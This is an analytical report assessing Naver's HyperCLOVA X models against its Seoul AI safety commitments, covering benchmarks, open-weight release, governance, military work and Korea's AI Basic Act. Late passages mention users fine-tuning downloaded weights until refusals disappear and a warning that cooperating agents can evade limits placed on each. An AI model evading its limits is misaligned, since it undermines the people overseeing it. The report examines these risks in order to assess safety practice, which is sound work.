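Naver's model did better on some tasks. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on simulated customer service, where a second AI model plays the customer. On airline requests, Naver's model scored 58 and GPT-5.1 scored 64. On telecom requests, GPT-5.1 scored 81, while Naver's model scored 65 or 92, depending on which model played the customer. Naver's model scored only 9.9 out of 100 on Terminal Bench Hard, a test of difficult jobs on a computer's command line. That low score is some reassurance about loss of control,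 since a model that can't finish such jobs would struggle to operate independently of people, but it isn't much evidence about the model's abilities in chemistry.

The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the 32B model probably fell outside them when Naver released it. But this excuses Naver only temporarily, because the most advanced models keep improving while a risk threshold such as "can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent" stays fixed. If the leading models reach that threshold one year, a company a year behind could reach it the next, with a model that nobody would call frontier AI by then.

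Naver is also working on a much larger model. 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported in June that Naver Cloud was developing a HyperCLOVA X model with 500 billion parameters for the second half of the year, to compete with Chinese models on performance for the price. In late October, a Naver spokesperson said work on larger models was under way, according to 이나연 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?…네이버, 모델 개발 전략 다변화*. A news search found no announcement that the 500-billion-parameter model had been released.

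### Why Naver lost its place in the national model project

In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud from a government project to develop national AI models. The official reason was a lack of technological originality, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver had used open-source video and audio encoders, the components that convert video and sound into a form a language model can process. Their licences allowed this, but the ministry wanted each team to reset the weights of any borrowed component and retrain it on the team's own data. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to compete for the place the ministry reopened.

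The five teams averaged 79.7 points, and the leader, LG AI Research, scored 90.2. Safety was one of several subjects in one set of tests. The ministry didn't remove Naver for failing on safety, and Naver didn't stop building its models, so the episode doesn't show whether Naver keeps its Seoul pledge. It is more awkward for Naver's case for sovereign AI, because the government decided that its entry wasn't independent enough.

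Naver has since started to share more of its development work. *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* (권, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Naver Cloud belongs to a coalition building Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Naver Cloud shares training data and practice environments with the coalition and uses Nvidia's training methods for HyperCLOVA X. This is a sensible way for a smaller developer to keep up, but sharing also limits what Naver could achieve by stopping development, since the other members could carry on with what Naver had already contributed.

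### What Naver has disclosed about its tests

Under its 2024 framework, Naver aimed to assess frontier AI for loss of control every three months. At that rate, it would have done about eight assessments before it released ASF 2.0, which doesn't include the three-month cycle. In August 2026, Naver's AI safety page included its ethics principles and ASF 2.0 but no assessment results. The same page linked to an annual security white paper and several privacy reports, so Naver does publish regular reports on other risks. But it never promised to publish the quarterly assessments, so their absence from the page doesn't break a commitment.

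Naver promised an AI Safety Progress Report in ASF 2.0, but three web searches turned up no copy. The framework was five months old in early December 2026 and sets no date for the first report, so it is too early to call this a broken promise.

In its reports, Naver says more about how it trains its models than about their dangerous abilities. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* groups its evaluations into text, vision and agent benchmarks, with no category for weapons or loss of control. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) lists Naver's safety methods as filtered data, red-teaming, refusal sampling and policy tuning. These methods can make a model less likely to give harmful answers, but the list doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, and Commitment IV depends on that residual risk.

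Naver does have people who could look for such problems. It has run a red team since the first half of 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* from April 2024. One of the team's test questions asked whether the model was curious about what would happen if someone sprayed hydrochloric acid on passers-by, and the model declined to answer. This tests whether the model responds appropriately to a violent question, but it doesn't measure how much help the model could give with a weapon, which takes longer and requires specialists.

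Naver's board has the final say on AI safety, and its risk management committee has three outside directors, according to the company's annual report, NAVER (2025). The chair is a law professor, and the other two come from insurance and investment management. It helps that they are independent of the product teams, but none of their listed careers is in AI, so they would depend on Naver's staff to explain a worrying test result. We can't tell from the list of members whether such a result has ever reached them.

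No public example has surfaced of Naver delaying or cancelling a model because of a severe risk, and neither has a published test of a Naver model by South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Naver may have tested every model carefully and found nothing that required it to stop, or it may never have run the tests. The public record would look the same in both cases, so it can't show whether Naver has kept its pledge.

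### Open weights and monitoring after release

Under the 2024 framework, Naver may deploy a low-risk general-purpose system and then monitor it. This works for a chatbot on Naver's own servers, because if users find a way to extract weapons instructions, Naver can block the requests, retrain the model or switch it off.

Naver cannot do any of this to copies of the 32B model that other people have downloaded. It could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it. A user with the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing, and Naver has no way to monitor this. Naver's licence sets conditions on use, but these are unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack.

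Naver therefore has to finish its safety case before it releases open weights. A fair estimate of residual risk would assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so testers would need to try removing them too, rather than rely on a good result from the version that refuses.

Open weights do have a safety benefit. University researchers or the AI Safety Institute don't need Naver's permission to test whether the model would help someone make weapons, and they can test it more thoroughly than a model that stays on Naver's servers. The 32B model was also far behind the leading models, so its release probably added little to existing risks. Releasing the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model that came close to the leaders would be much harder to defend.

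### AI Tab and the agents that follow

The best evidence that Naver uses its new process is AI Tab, a search service it launched fully in June 2026. Naver told Lee that it applied CHEC 2.0, its ethics and safety review, at every stage from design to launch. Naver published ASF 2.0 only in July, so by its account staff were using the review before the public had read about it.

Naver hasn't described what the reviewers found, so it's unclear whether they delayed the launch, required changes or approved the first version as it was. AI Tab runs on a HyperCLOVA X model adapted for search, and a review of the service doesn't show whether anyone checked that model for severe risks during training. The service has since passed 10 million users, according to 이나연, so it is a serious test of Naver's everyday safety work, but it doesn't test the Seoul pledge.

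Naver's next product could be a harder test of the pledge. 이데일리 (2026), in *네이버, 개인형 AI 에이전트 앱 연내 출시…외부 사이트 작업 수행*, reported in November that Naver would release a personal agent by the end of the year. The agent would make bookings and shop for users, including on websites that Naver doesn't run. At an event in Seoul that month, Nvidia's Jonathan Cohen warned that agents working together can get around limits placed on each of them, as 권 reported. Agents that evade their limits are a small, testable form of the control problem that Naver dropped from its framework, although a mistaken booking is far less serious than human disempowerment.

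### Military and security models

In July 2026 Naver Cloud agreed with a Korea University research centre to develop AI for military command, control and battlefield awareness. The few public details come from the OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The database classes the agreement as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, and records no harm so far. The summary doesn't specify whether the systems would select targets, which model they would use or who could overrule them.

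The agreement fits Naver's wider move into defence. A month earlier, Naver Cloud had presented a small model called HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B at a military science conference, with drones and tactical vehicles among its uses, as 강 (2026) reported in *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개…“국방 환경 최적화”*.

Battlefield command would presumably count as a "special purpose" in the 2024 matrix. Whether Naver could supply the system to authorised users or had to withhold it would then depend on how Naver rated the need for guardrails. Restricting access to authorised users would be easy with an army. A system that advises commanders where to fire seems to have a high need for guardrails, while one that translates radio messages may not. Naver hasn't published a rating for either kind of system.

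Building military AI doesn't by itself break the Seoul pledge, because the commitments don't prohibit defence work and a small model on a drone may never count as frontier AI. The agreement is a better test of whether Naver still uses the special-purpose rules it wrote in 2024.

Naver's cybersecurity work raises a similar problem. In September the science ministry chose Naver Cloud to lead development of a specialised security model, 이나연 reported. A model that finds software weaknesses for engineers to repair could also find them for attackers. Limiting it to authorised users would be a reasonable safeguard only if Naver also protected the weights from theft.

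### What the AI Basic Act requires of large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act adds legal duties to Naver's voluntary ones. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a process for handling safety incidents. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) puts the threshold for these "high-performance" systems at 10^26 operations. The paper gives this as a rate per second, apparently by mistake, since Article 32 counts the total computation used in training. The figure comes from a draft decree of September 2025, so the final rule could differ.

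Naver's 32B model is far below that figure. Naver trained it on 6 trillion tokens in the first of four stages and doesn't give totals for the others. By the usual rule of thumb, the first stage took:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations

That is a little over 1% of the threshold. Naver would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens to reach it with a model of this size, so the later stages can't plausibly have made up the difference.

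The 500-billion-parameter model could come much closer to the legal threshold. If it used all its parameters for every token, training it on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, or 18% of the threshold. With 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, it would reach 54%. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and if this one does, the figures would be much lower. Naver would probably stay below the threshold either way, but the full-parameter estimates are at least 15 times the first-stage total for the 32B model. Under the 2024 framework, a sixfold rise was enough to trigger an early loss-of-control check.

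The law is also weaker than Commitment IV for models above the threshold. Article 32 requires developers to reduce risks but does not require them to abandon a model when the reductions fail. Seungmin Helen Lee reports criticism that the Act's requirements mostly cover process rather than whether the resulting systems are safe. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year. If Naver's testers found that the new model could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, only the company's voluntary promise would commit it to stop training.
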